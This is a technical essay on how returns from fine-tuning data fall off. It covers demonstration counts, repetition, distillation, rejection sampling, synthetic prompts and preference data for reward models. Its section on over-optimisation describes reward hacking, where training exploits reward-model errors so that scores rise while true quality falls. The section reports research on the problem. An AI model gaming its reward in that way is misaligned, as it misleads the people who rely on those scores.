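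In both cases, the last increase brought the biggest gain, so the curves were steepening, whereas a power law this shallow would be nearly straight on the same scale. With so few data points, the steepening could be chance. It could also reflect a threshold in long tasks, since an agent has to get many steps right before it scores at all. Neither curve had reached a plateau, and a team that stopped at 30,000 agent examples because the previous 20,000 had added only two points would have stopped too early.

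### Repeating examples or adding new ones

All of these curves depend on how many passes, or epochs, the model makes through the data. LIMA's training ran for up to 15 passes, LIMO's for 15 and s1's for five. A model can therefore get a lot of training from a small set, and differences that seem to come from set size may come from repetition instead.

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fixed the amount of training at 51,200 updates, each on one example, and varied how many different examples the model saw. Olmo 3 7B averaged 17% on two years of AIME and on GPQA after one pass through 51,200 examples, and 38% after 128 passes through 400 examples.

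Standard theory would predict the opposite. By the end, the model had memorised the 400 answers almost word for word, and its loss on held-out examples was rising, the usual sign of overfitting. The gains levelled off at around the point of full memorisation, so the researchers suggest using accuracy on the training tokens to decide when to stop, for both larger and smaller models. Training past that point was riskier for some models. Qwen3-4B peaked at an average of 29% after eight passes and fell to 12% after 128 passes.

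Their appendix suggests why repetition helped so much. After one pass through 51,200 examples, Olmo 3 finished only 31% of its answers on GPQA, and the rest ran on until they hit the length limit. After 16 passes through 3,200 examples, it finished 99%. Among finished answers, 43% were correct after the single pass and 41% after the repeated passes. Much of the gain on GPQA therefore seems to come from learning to stop and give an answer, though repetition could have improved the reasoning too, since the single-pass model may have finished mainly the easier questions. Learning to stop is closer to learning a format than a skill, which fits the researchers' suggestion that the training brings out abilities the model already has. It would also explain why they found that demonstrations with wrong final answers worked about as well as correct ones.

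None of this makes new examples worthless. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B for 640 updates in three ways:

| Different examples | Passes | Examples per update | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0% | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7% | 59.9% | 63.4% |
| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0% | 63.3% | 68.9% |

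Eight passes through 2,500 examples easily beat one pass through 20,000, with the same amount of computation. Eight passes through 20,000 examples did better still, but took eight times as much computation. With the number of passes held at eight, using eight times as much data raised the AIME score by about four points, or a little over one point per doubling. Going from one pass to eight on the same 20,000 examples raised it much more, by 18 points.

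The evidence is less clear for shorter, more routine tasks. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied four tasks from customers of their employer, Baseten. With 5,000 examples, loss on held-out data was lowest after about two passes and then rose. They advise using any good new examples before repeating old ones. But scores on each customer's own evaluation held steady or improved up to eight passes. The models did get worse at following other kinds of instructions, which wouldn't show up in a test of the trained task.

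Repeating the same solutions can also make a model more likely to lose a skill in later training. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) trained a small set of added weights on each of two copies of a model. One copy saw 579 worked solutions about eight times each, and the other saw 4,480 solutions once each. Both then solved about 95% of a set of competition problems. After further training of the same added weights on everyday instructions, the copy that had seen repeated solutions dropped to 86%, while the other stayed at 95%. A third copy, which saw the same 579 problems repeatedly but with a different correct solution on most visits, lost nothing. Where new problems are scarce, training on several solutions to each problem may therefore be safer than repeating one. Guha and colleagues also found that using several solutions per problem was an effective way to enlarge a dataset,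 by a factor of at least 16.

### What decides the slope

How fast returns fall depends most on whether the demonstrations teach a style or a skill. A model learns a format from about 100 examples, or from many passes through a few hundred if the format is a long chain of working that ends in an answer. In mathematics and agent tasks, new examples keep improving performance for much longer. A skill can still improve slowly, as in coding, where each doubling of the demonstrations gives a 3% gain.

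Coverage also matters, because more examples of one kind of prompt can stop helping while examples of another kind still help. LIMA's 1,000 examples contained no conversations longer than one exchange, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in test conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations to the training set, it failed on one of 46. By contrast, 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers had not improved the grades of their smaller model.

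More variety isn't always better, though. Guha and colleagues got better results from the best one or two sources of questions than from a mix of eight or 16. A wider mix helps when it adds something the model will need, but it hurts when it replaces good questions with weaker ones. Similarly, in the doubling table, doubling Conifer, whose prompts resemble those in IFEval, helps about twice as much as doubling Dolly, whose prompts don't.

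Low-quality demonstrations can make the return negative. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on low-quality mathematics solutions, its score on a coding benchmark fell from 37.5% to 20.4%, and its mathematics scores dropped slightly. For reasoning data, hard questions and full working seem to matter more than correct answers. Only about 54% of the s1 demonstrations had correct answers, and Guha and colleagues gained little from filtering out wrong ones. Ren and colleagues raised Qwen3-14B's AIME score from 14.7% to 41.7% by training it on demonstrations of a toy arithmetic game, as long as the demonstrations included the working.

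A stronger base model usually gains more from the same data. The same 20,000 mathematics examples added 51 points on AIME for Qwen3-14B, 36 for Qwen3-8B and 15 for the older InternLM2.5-20B, so the base model's ability matters more here than its number of parameters. Whether a stronger model's curve is also steeper depends on whether gains are measured in points or as percentages. In the GSM8K fits, going from 1,000 to 2,000 examples adds 5.5 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 4.7 for the 8-billion one, but the larger model's gain is a smaller percentage of its score. O'Neill and colleagues found almost no difference in percentage terms between the three model sizes they tried. At each size, tripling the data from 5,000 examples cut the held-out loss by about 20% on one task and 8% on another.

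If a team trains for one pass at each dataset size, a larger set also means more training, so the team's curve includes gains that the model could have got from more training on the old examples. This overstates the value of buying more demonstrations. A cheap check is to train for longer on the existing data, while monitoring whether the model gets worse in other ways, before measuring what a new batch adds.

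## What do model-written demonstrations add?

Models wrote most of the reasoning demonstrations in the experiments above, and most of Llama 3's. They can supply demonstrations in three ways. In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) writes answers for a weaker model (the student) to imitate. In rejection sampling, which Meta used for Llama 2, developers keep only the model's own answers that pass a check or score well. A model can also invent prompts, usually called synthetic prompts, which it or another model answers.

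A teacher model may know facts or methods that the student lacks. In rejection sampling, the student writes every answer itself, so the new information comes from the filter that separates good answers from bad ones. Synthetic prompts cover tasks that the old prompts left out, so a teacher or a filter can correct the student on those tasks too. Many projects combine all three.

### Why unfiltered copies teach nothing

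A model that trains on its own answers, exactly as it wrote them, gets none of this. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, give a one-line proof. SFT moves the parameters in the direction that makes each training answer likelier, written $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Averaged over answers the model writes itself, that direction is

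$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to one. With a finite set of answers the updates don't cancel exactly, but what remains is noise. In practice the result can be a worse model, as *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) found when Qwen3-4B trained on its own unfiltered code.

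Zhang and colleagues at Apple then found a way around their own proof by changing how the model sampled its answers. They had Qwen3-30B-Instruct write one answer to each of about 10,000 programming problems, adjusting the temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads its choices over possible tokens, and cutting off the least likely tokens. They didn't check whether the programs worked. After SFT on these answers, the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Adjusting the original model's temperature without any training raised its score to at most 43.5%.

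The extra information here comes from the sampling rule, which crudely filters out very unlikely tokens on the assumption that they are usually mistakes. The gains don't seem to come mainly from correct programs. In one test, the temperature was set so high, with no cut-off, that about 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, and the fine-tuned model still reached 48.1%. All six models tested improved by between 2 and 13 points, but the gains were in code, and the larger models' mathematics scores stayed about the same.

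### Rejection sampling step by step

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, used a simple form of rejection sampling with Google's PaLM 2 models:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems with 7,500 for training.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and discards the solutions that got it wrong.
3. The team keeps at most ten solutions per problem, so that easy problems don't fill the dataset.
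4. The team fine-tunes the original base model on what is left.
5. The fine-tuned model writes the solutions for the next round.

Suppose there are only four problems, with these invented results:

| Problem | Correct solutions out of 32 | Solutions kept | Information from the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 0.1 bits |
| B | 8 | 8 | 2 bits |
| C | 1 | 1 | 5 bits |
| D | 0 | 0 | none |

Without the limit of ten, problem A would supply 30 of the 39 examples. With it, A supplies 10 of 19.

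The last column follows from what the filter does to the model's probabilities. If the model solves a problem in a share $s$ of its attempts, then removing the wrong solutions makes each correct one $1/s$ times as likely:

$$\pi_{\text{kept}}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{s} \quad \text{for correct } y, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The distance between the old probabilities and the new ones, measured as in the RLHF penalty, is $\log_2(1/s)$ bits. The model can learn little from Problem A because it already solves it. It can learn much more from Problem C, though a single success may be a fluke, since bad reasoning can lead to the right answer. Problem D is another case of cold start, because the model never succeeds and so produces no solutions to keep.

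On MATH, the largest PaLM 2 model gained about six points and reached 41.9% after three rounds. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3%, so drawing fresh solutions from the improved model helped a little. On a smaller set of 2,342 coding problems, most of the gain came in the first round and the second made the model worse, probably because it overfit to so few problems. In a later experiment on writing programs, *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) found that the share of tasks a model could solve within eight tries rose in both rounds of self-training, but concluded that self-training does not compound.

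If the filter supplies the information, a better filter should supply more. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) tested this on code by changing the filter while keeping the training method the same, and identified the filter's precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) as the cause of the gain. A model can even filter its own solutions. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Qwen3-4B improved after training on those of its own solutions that it had judged correct. The best data came from generating many candidates and requiring repeated judgements to agree. With few candidates, this requirement left too little data to train on.

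### What a teacher can pass on

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested this claim with base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, largely conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

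Yet on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general academic knowledge, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. They had learned ChatGPT's style. For example, when asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the best imitation model used the same layout as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the content was completely wrong. The crowd workers often missed such errors, much as GPT-4o preferred the friendly but wrong mathematics answers of the model trained on LIMA's data.

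More imitation data barely changed the ratings, while a larger base model raised them steadily. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open-source developers should work on better base models. But when they trained a model only on 6,000 factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had written to be similar to those in one benchmark, the model's score on that benchmark came close to ChatGPT's. Broad imitation had failed partly because the examples contained so few of the facts in the tests.

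Distillation of reasoning has worked much better. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the base model Qwen2.5-32B on different writers' solutions to 50 competition-style mathematics problems. They tested each version on 256 problems from recent competitions.

| Who wrote the solutions | Number of solutions | Score |
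|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model | 50 | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model | 2,499 | 12.3% |
| The same model, shown 20 examples of reasoning | 4,953 | 11.5% |
| People, in four successive versions | 50 | 3.9% to 5.5% |
| People, with edits by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 50 | 7.8% to 10.0% |

For comparison, a specialised mathematics model with 72 billion parameters scored 11.7%. Fine-tuning on only 20 of the reasoning model's solutions produced a higher score, 17.1%.

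The people who wrote the demonstrations were former competition solvers, and the researchers had asked them to write down their thinking in great detail. Later versions also included false starts and simpler special cases. Du and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations still didn't work because people tend to solve a problem first and write it up afterwards, which leaves out the search. A reasoning model does its searching in the text it writes. Inserting self-checks into ordinary solutions didn't help either, so the student model must have been learning more than a few stock phrases.

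There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the gap. It is based on 50 problems, and the researchers could choose a correct solution from the reasoning model's 512 attempts at each one. The reasoning model also belongs to the same family as the student, so its text may have been easier for the student to learn from. When the researchers trained versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters on the same examples, neither learned to reason this way. That fits the 2023 emphasis on base models, although Guha and colleagues got large gains from a model with 7 billion parameters by using far more data.

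The 2023 warning still holds for facts, since a student can't learn a fact that its demonstrations don't contain. But every reasoning demonstration shows the same habits of trying, checking and starting again, and a capable student can use them on new problems. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) argues that a teacher's written reasoning can add elements of reasoning that reinforcement learning alone would not, and that later reinforcement learning can build on them.

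### More answers or more questions?

A team with a teacher model and a set of prompts can keep generating answers indefinitely. *When Does Generating More Help?* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, July 2026) separates two ways of enlarging such a dataset. Fixed-source synthesis collects more answers to the same questions from the same teacher. Source expansion adds new questions, or a stronger or additional teacher. Earlier studies had typically expanded the source as the dataset grew, so it was unclear whether the gains came from the additional data or the expanded source.

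The researchers took 1,833 graduate-level mathematics questions and 2,010 physics questions. A teacher answered each one repeatedly until it had 32 correct answers, with another model comparing its answers to the reference. Students then trained on the first 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 answers per question. These are the scores at the two largest sizes:

| Teacher | Student | Mathematics, 16 answers | Mathematics, 32 answers | Physics, 16 answers | Physics, 32 answers |
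|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen2-7B | 39.8% | 42.4% | 28.5% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 36.7% | 38.6% | 31.1% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2-7B | 32.9% | 33.8% | 25.6% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-8B | 34.1% | 34.0% | 26.9% | 26.7% |

The last doubling still added about two points with the stronger teacher, but less than a point or nothing with the weaker one. Changing the teacher made a larger difference. At 32 answers in mathematics, Qwen2-7B scored 8.6 points higher with DeepSeek's answers than with Qwen2.5-72B's.

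Guo and colleagues describe the curve with a formula that has a ceiling:

$$P(r) \approx P_\infty - A\,r^{-\alpha}$$

$P(r)$ is the student's score with $r$ answers per question, $P_\infty$ is the best score this source can produce, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. The formula comes from a simple picture of learning in which a source contains many separate skills and each round of answers includes a given skill with probability $q$. The chance that a skill has not appeared after $r$ rounds is $(1-q)^r$. A skill with $q = 0.5$ is almost certain to appear within ten rounds, while one with $q = 0.01$ has a 72% chance of still being missing after 32. A skill with $q = 0$ never appears, and only a new question or a new teacher can supply it.

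The evidence for a ceiling is weaker than the formula suggests. When fitted to the smaller sizes, the formula predicted the scores at 32 answers with an average error of 0.45 points, but a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which has no ceiling, did almost as well, with an error of 0.54. Larger sets also meant more training, since every student made eight passes through its data. The best evidence for a limit is that the weaker teacher's students stopped improving at about 34% in mathematics, while the teacher itself scored 46.6%.

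The comparison between more answers and more questions is cleaner because it holds the total number of examples fixed. The same total can come from eight answers to every question, 16 answers to half of them or 32 answers to a quarter. In physics, using all the questions worked best at every dataset size. In mathematics, it made no difference with small datasets but worked better with large ones. In a larger test with about 320,000 questions from mixed scientific subjects, one answer each to more questions also beat several answers each to 80,000 or 160,000 questions, and the gap grew with dataset size.

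For the same amount of data, new questions written by the teacher helped less than more answers to the original questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about four variations on each original question. Students improved when they trained on these with the same number of answers per question, but that also meant four times as much data. The variations stayed within the field and subfield of the originals, so they may have added little coverage.

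Synthetic prompts can do better when they are more varied. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes Unnatural Instructions, a 2023 dataset of varied tasks that models wrote with little human labour. Training on it gave results comparable to training on carefully curated human data. Synthetic prompts need their own filter, however, because a model can write a flawed question and then answer it confidently. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), the model must solve each question it invents separately and reach the proposed answer again. The method also discards questions on which every attempt agrees, because the model has nothing left to learn from them.

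Guo and colleagues tried other ways of getting more out of a fixed source, including varying the temperature, writing answers from the viewpoint of invented characters, selecting for variety, and repairing mistakes. None reliably beat plain rejection sampling. Removing the filter did little harm. In physics it raised the share of wrong answers from 3% to 43%, but the student's best score went up by 0.3 points. Part of that increase came from harder questions that the filter had excluded. With the questions held the same, wrong answers rose to 15% and the score fell by half a point. So a filter matters much less when a strong teacher writes the answers than when a model learns from its own, where the filter is the only source of information.

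### Larger students can use more

The useful amount of synthetic data also depends on the student model. In *OPTIMSYN* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a large Qwen model wrote question-and-answer pairs from medical documents, guided by instructions that a second model had learned to tailor to the student. An 8-billion-parameter student improved clearly with the first 5,000 to 10,000 examples and stopped gaining on most benchmarks at around 25,000 to 30,000. At 40,000, some of its scores had fallen. A 14-billion-parameter student did best overall at 40,000, although it peaked earlier on one benchmark.

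Small models may stop benefiting from more data sooner, but repeated source documents could also explain the result. The generator wrote each pair from a single document, and there were 26,435 medical documents. If the larger sets drew on the same documents, growth beyond that point was fixed-source synthesis, and the 8-billion-parameter student stopped gaining at about the size where the documents began to repeat. The larger student may have been better at using second questions about the same text. These results come from one field and one method of generation, so 30,000 is not a general limit.

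### Human answers and human examples

Singh and colleagues made one of the fairest comparisons of human-written and model-written demonstrations. They took about 5,000 MATH problems that PaLM 2 had solved at least once, then trained one copy of the model on a human solution to each problem and another copy on one of the model's own correct solutions. The copy trained on the model's own solutions did better. They suspect these solutions were easier to learn from because they were closer to how the model already wrote. A smaller PaLM 2 model also did better when trained on the larger model's solutions than on the human ones.

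Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, got a different result on two other tasks, deciding whether a text supports a claim and answering questions about a text. They kept the size of the training set fixed and replaced a growing share of the human-written examples with ones written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. On almost all of their eight datasets, replacing up to 90% reduced performance only a little, but replacing the last 10% reduced it substantially. With 5,000 training examples, including just 125 human-written ones reliably worked better than including none.

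Ashok and May also estimated how many extra synthetic examples it would take to match the gain from 200 human ones. The medians on four datasets were 237, about 6,000, 17,000 and 37,000, so one human example matched between one and about 185 synthetic ones. The higher figures are extrapolations, and they advise against taking them literally. GPT-3.5 is also a weak teacher model by current standards, although the pattern held with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

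Singh and colleagues used human-written problems and replaced only the solutions. Ashok and May had the model write the claims and questions as well as the answers, then tested the student on claims and questions written by people. The synthetic questions were longer than the human ones, and the synthetic examples followed the source text's wording more closely. Along with the results on adding questions, this comparison suggests that human prompts are harder to replace than human answers, though neither experiment varied prompts and answers separately.

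### Where human effort goes instead

Model-written answers make demonstrations cheaper, but the tenth answer to an old prompt may teach the model almost nothing. People still have to supply what Singh and colleagues list as requirements of their method: a set of problems for each new task and a way to score the answers. Scoring requires reference answers for mathematics and tests for code. An hour of an expert's time may be better spent on 20 hard problems with known answers than on one polished solution.

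Some human-written answers are still worth buying. Specialists may be the only good source for tasks that no available model does well, and including a small share of human-written answers can keep a dataset close to what people ask and write. Human-written answers also let a team fine-tune a model without relying on another company's. The developers of Lucie-7B, an open multilingual model, showed this by releasing a version fine-tuned only on human-produced data. According to *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), that version did less well on some benchmarks than one trained partly on ChatGPT's output.

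Open-ended requests, such as those for advice or an explanation for a child, usually have no reference answer or test, so the filter has to be a person's judgement or a reward model trained on such judgements, as it was for Llama 2 and Llama 3. Comparison data can therefore improve a model through better demonstrations as well as through preference tuning, and a team that counts only the gains from preference tuning will undervalue it.

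## How fast do returns from more preference data fall?

Comparisons usually improve a language model by way of a reward model, so the returns from more comparisons can be measured in how accurately the reward model predicts people's choices or in how good the final model's answers are. Researchers have measured the reward model's accuracy far more often because it takes only a set of held-out comparisons, but a team's goal is better answers. Higher accuracy doesn't always lead to better answers, since a reward model that is right about most ordinary pairs may still give high scores to bad answers of a kind it has never seen.

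### What a doubling adds to accuracy

In an early estimate, each doubling of the number of preference comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, up to 65,000 examples. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites this figure from OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). It applies to a single task, summarising Reddit posts.

At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, fitted a formula to reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters:

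$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\,\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\,\log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

$P$ is the number of parameters in the reward model and $D$ is the number of comparisons. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, doubling $D$ adds 0.015 × 0.693, or about 1.0 percentage point. With base 10, it adds only 0.45 points. Natural logarithms are more likely, since they are the usual convention in machine learning, and they bring the formula close to OpenAI's estimate.

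On that reading, the largest reward model gets 71.5% of pairs right after 80,000 comparisons and 72.6% after 160,000. Reaching 80% would take about 22 million comparisons, though that is a very long extrapolation. The return on each comparison is inversely proportional to the number already collected, so the next thousand comparisons add 0.14 percentage points after the first 10,000 but only 0.02 after 80,000. Doubling the data raises accuracy about as much as quadrupling the size of the reward model, regardless of the starting point.

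The formula covers only comparisons about helpfulness. The trend was less regular when Bai and colleagues mixed in comparisons about harmful requests, and on OpenAI's summarisation data it changed abruptly somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. The formula also can't hold for very small datasets. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reward models of every size they tried did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The accuracy of Llama 2's reward models was still rising at 2.9 million comparisons.

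Repeating preference data doesn't seem to help the way repeating reasoning demonstrations does. When Gao and colleagues made four passes through their comparisons instead of one, the quality of the answers their reward model selected didn't change. One pass through four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. Their reward models were small and trained on artificial labels, but the difference makes sense because a reward model has to learn what people prefer, whereas repeated demonstrations can bring out an ability the model already has.

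### Which comparisons, and how clean the labels are

A gain per doubling describes one dataset, tested on held-out pairs from the same dataset. Shen, Sharma and Qin trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on growing samples of four public datasets. More data improved results on held-out pairs, most of all with SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where a doubling added 2.4% to 4.7% depending on the model. The larger reward models gained less from each doubling.

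But when the same reward models were tested on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning, more data didn't help for most datasets and kinds of task, and sometimes it hurt. Results depended on how well the dataset matched the task. UltraFeedback was best for chat at every sample size, Anthropic's HH-RLHF for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety. In one case, 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. The paper doesn't name the task, but it was probably safety and can't have been reasoning, so the result doesn't prove that SafeRLHF is better in general. A team that needs its model to handle unsafe requests well would waste most of its money if it bought another 130,000 comparisons about something else.

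Shen, Sharma and Qin also tested the effect of wrong labels by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a share of the pairs. They describe performance as largely unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept 79% to 95% of their original accuracy.

The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose a share $P$ of people prefer answer A, and someone then flips a share $f$ of the labels at random. The share of labels favouring A becomes

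$$P' = f + (1-2f)\,P$$

With $f = 0.3$, a 90% preference for A becomes 66%. A is still preferred, so a reward model with enough data ranks the pair correctly and its accuracy falls little. But the model becomes less confident. Shen, Sharma and Qin found that its predictions clustered closer to 50% as they added noise.

But noise shrinks A's lead over 50% to 40% of its former size, and measuring a lead that small takes about six times as many labels. Random flips are also the least harmful kind of error. If annotators consistently favour longer answers, for example, their mistakes all favour length, and collecting more labels only reinforces that bias in the reward model.

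### Tens of millions of comparisons

In 2025, two projects trained on far more comparisons than anyone had bought from annotators. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, got theirs free by pairing answers on Stack Exchange that had received different numbers of votes. They trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million such pairs, in a single pass, and followed the loss on three kinds of test:

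| Kind of test | Example | Effect of more comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Spotting a well-written answer that is off the topic or has an error planted in it | Loss fell steadily at all three sizes |
| Objective | Telling a correct solution to a mathematics or coding problem from an incorrect one | Loss fell on every test for the 72-billion model, on some for the 7-billion one and on none for the smallest |
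| Subjective | Predicting which chatbot answer a user preferred | No downward trend at any size |

The last row is a problem because most people think a reward model is for predicting what users prefer. Wang and colleagues trace part of the problem to style. Early in training, the model got 82% of pairs right when the winning answer was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. More data gradually raised the second figure without lowering the first, so the model came to rely less on length. Many users, and the GPT-4 judge in one of the tests, still favour long answers, so this improvement looked like a decline. But even after correcting for style, the results didn't steadily improve with more data, and the researchers don't explain why.

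They then used the forum-trained model as a starting point for training on ordinary preference datasets. Each resulting 7-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 answers to each prompt in Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests:

| Preference dataset | Comparisons | Score without forum votes | Score with forum votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 67.9 | 72.1 |
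| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 72.4 | 74.6 |

The datasets differ in more than size, so the rows don't isolate the effect of size. Still, forum votes plus 7,000 careful comparisons did better than 100,000 comparisons alone. Cheap data such as forum votes can replace many of the comparisons a team would otherwise buy, and it reduces the gain from those the team still buys.

Adding free comparisons doesn't always improve a reward model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. In tests on an early version of the collection, they took a reward model trained on a small, clean seed set and added 12 million unfiltered pairs, which did not improve it. When they filtered the pairs first, accuracy kept rising as they added more. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on only about 290,000 of the filtered pairs, 1.8% of the total,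 already beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Their method relied on a small amount of careful human work. Annotators checked a core set of labels, and language models then judged the rest with similar human-checked examples in front of them. In a trial of one round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. A further experiment varied what the annotators had to work with:

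| How annotators judged the pairs | Gain over the seed model |
|---|---|
| Saw only the conversation and the two answers | 0.4 points |
| Also saw notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 1.1 points |
| Could also use search engines and AI assistants to check facts and code | 3.2 points |

For comparison, adding three points under the formula from Bai and colleagues would take about eight times as many comparisons. The scales differ, but paying an annotator to look things up may be a much better use of money than paying a second and third annotator to guess.

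Correcting bad labels also helped. Liu and colleagues had discarded 14 million of their 40 million pairs. When they took discarded pairs whose labels appeared to be reversed, swapped the answers and added them to the other 26 million, the average score rose from 85.8% to 88.6%. These results are all for accuracy, however, and even higher accuracy on one test doesn't always mean higher accuracy on others. Among earlier open reward models, an increase from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench didn't reliably come with higher scores on seven newer tests.

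### Over-optimisation

Training favours answers that score highly, including some that the reward model overrates. As a team optimises harder against an imperfect reward model, the true quality of the answers rises at first, then levels off and falls, while their scores keep rising. This is called over-optimisation, or usually reward hacking when the model has found a particular trick that earns high scores.

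Measuring the effect with people would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose judgements they treated as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller reward models on those labels and optimised against them in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. At each stage, they scored the results with the gold model.

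They measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's with $d$, the square root of the distance $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ in the RLHF penalty. Two simple formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly quality improves at the start, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. The two methods have different constants. For best-of-$n$, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$ with a gain of 1, and the gain falls back to zero by $d = 4$. A better reward model with $\beta = 0.2$ moves the peak to $d = 2.5$ and raises the gain there to 1.25.

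Random error in the reward model is part of the explanation. If a score is an answer's true quality plus random error, the highest-scoring answers tend to be ones whose error was positive. When the error varies as much as the quality, only half of each apparent gain is real. However, Gao and colleagues show that well-behaved random error can slow the improvement but not reverse it. The decline must have another cause, such as errors that grow as the answers become less like those in the comparisons.

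Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation. Larger reward models did the same, and the constants changed smoothly enough with model size to be predicted. The constants showed no such clear pattern as the number of comparisons grew.

Bai and colleagues had seen signs of the same thing with real human labels. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and ran reinforcement learning using one of the reward models. For about the first 150,000 training samples, both models' scores for the answers rose together. After that, the scores from the model used in training kept rising, but the other model's scores didn't rise to match. The scores diverged later when the reward models were larger.

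*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, for DPO-style methods, even though DPO has no separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the GPT-4 win rates well, although a plain quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well.

### The square-root-of-log law

The link between quality and the number of comparisons stayed unclear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one and tested it. For $M$ comparisons and a limit $K$ on how far the model may move, measured by $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, the improvement over the starting model grows roughly as

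$$\text{gain} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The theory starts from a simple picture. There is a large stock of possible answers, and their true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A share $p$ of them is relevant to any given prompt. The task is to pick a good one using only the comparisons. The exact ceiling is then

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

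The square root of a logarithm comes from picking the best of many random draws. On average, the best of 10 draws from a bell curve is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5, the best of 1,000 is 3.2 and the best of 10,000 is 3.9. Each tenfold increase adds less than the last, and the maximum of $n$ draws grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log n}$.

The proof sets two separate limits on the gain. The first comes from $K$. A model that may move only a distance $K$ has about as much freedom as someone picking the best of $e^K$ answers. More precisely, a standard inequality shows that for any positive number $t$,

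$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

and the tightest choice, $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, gives a ceiling of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

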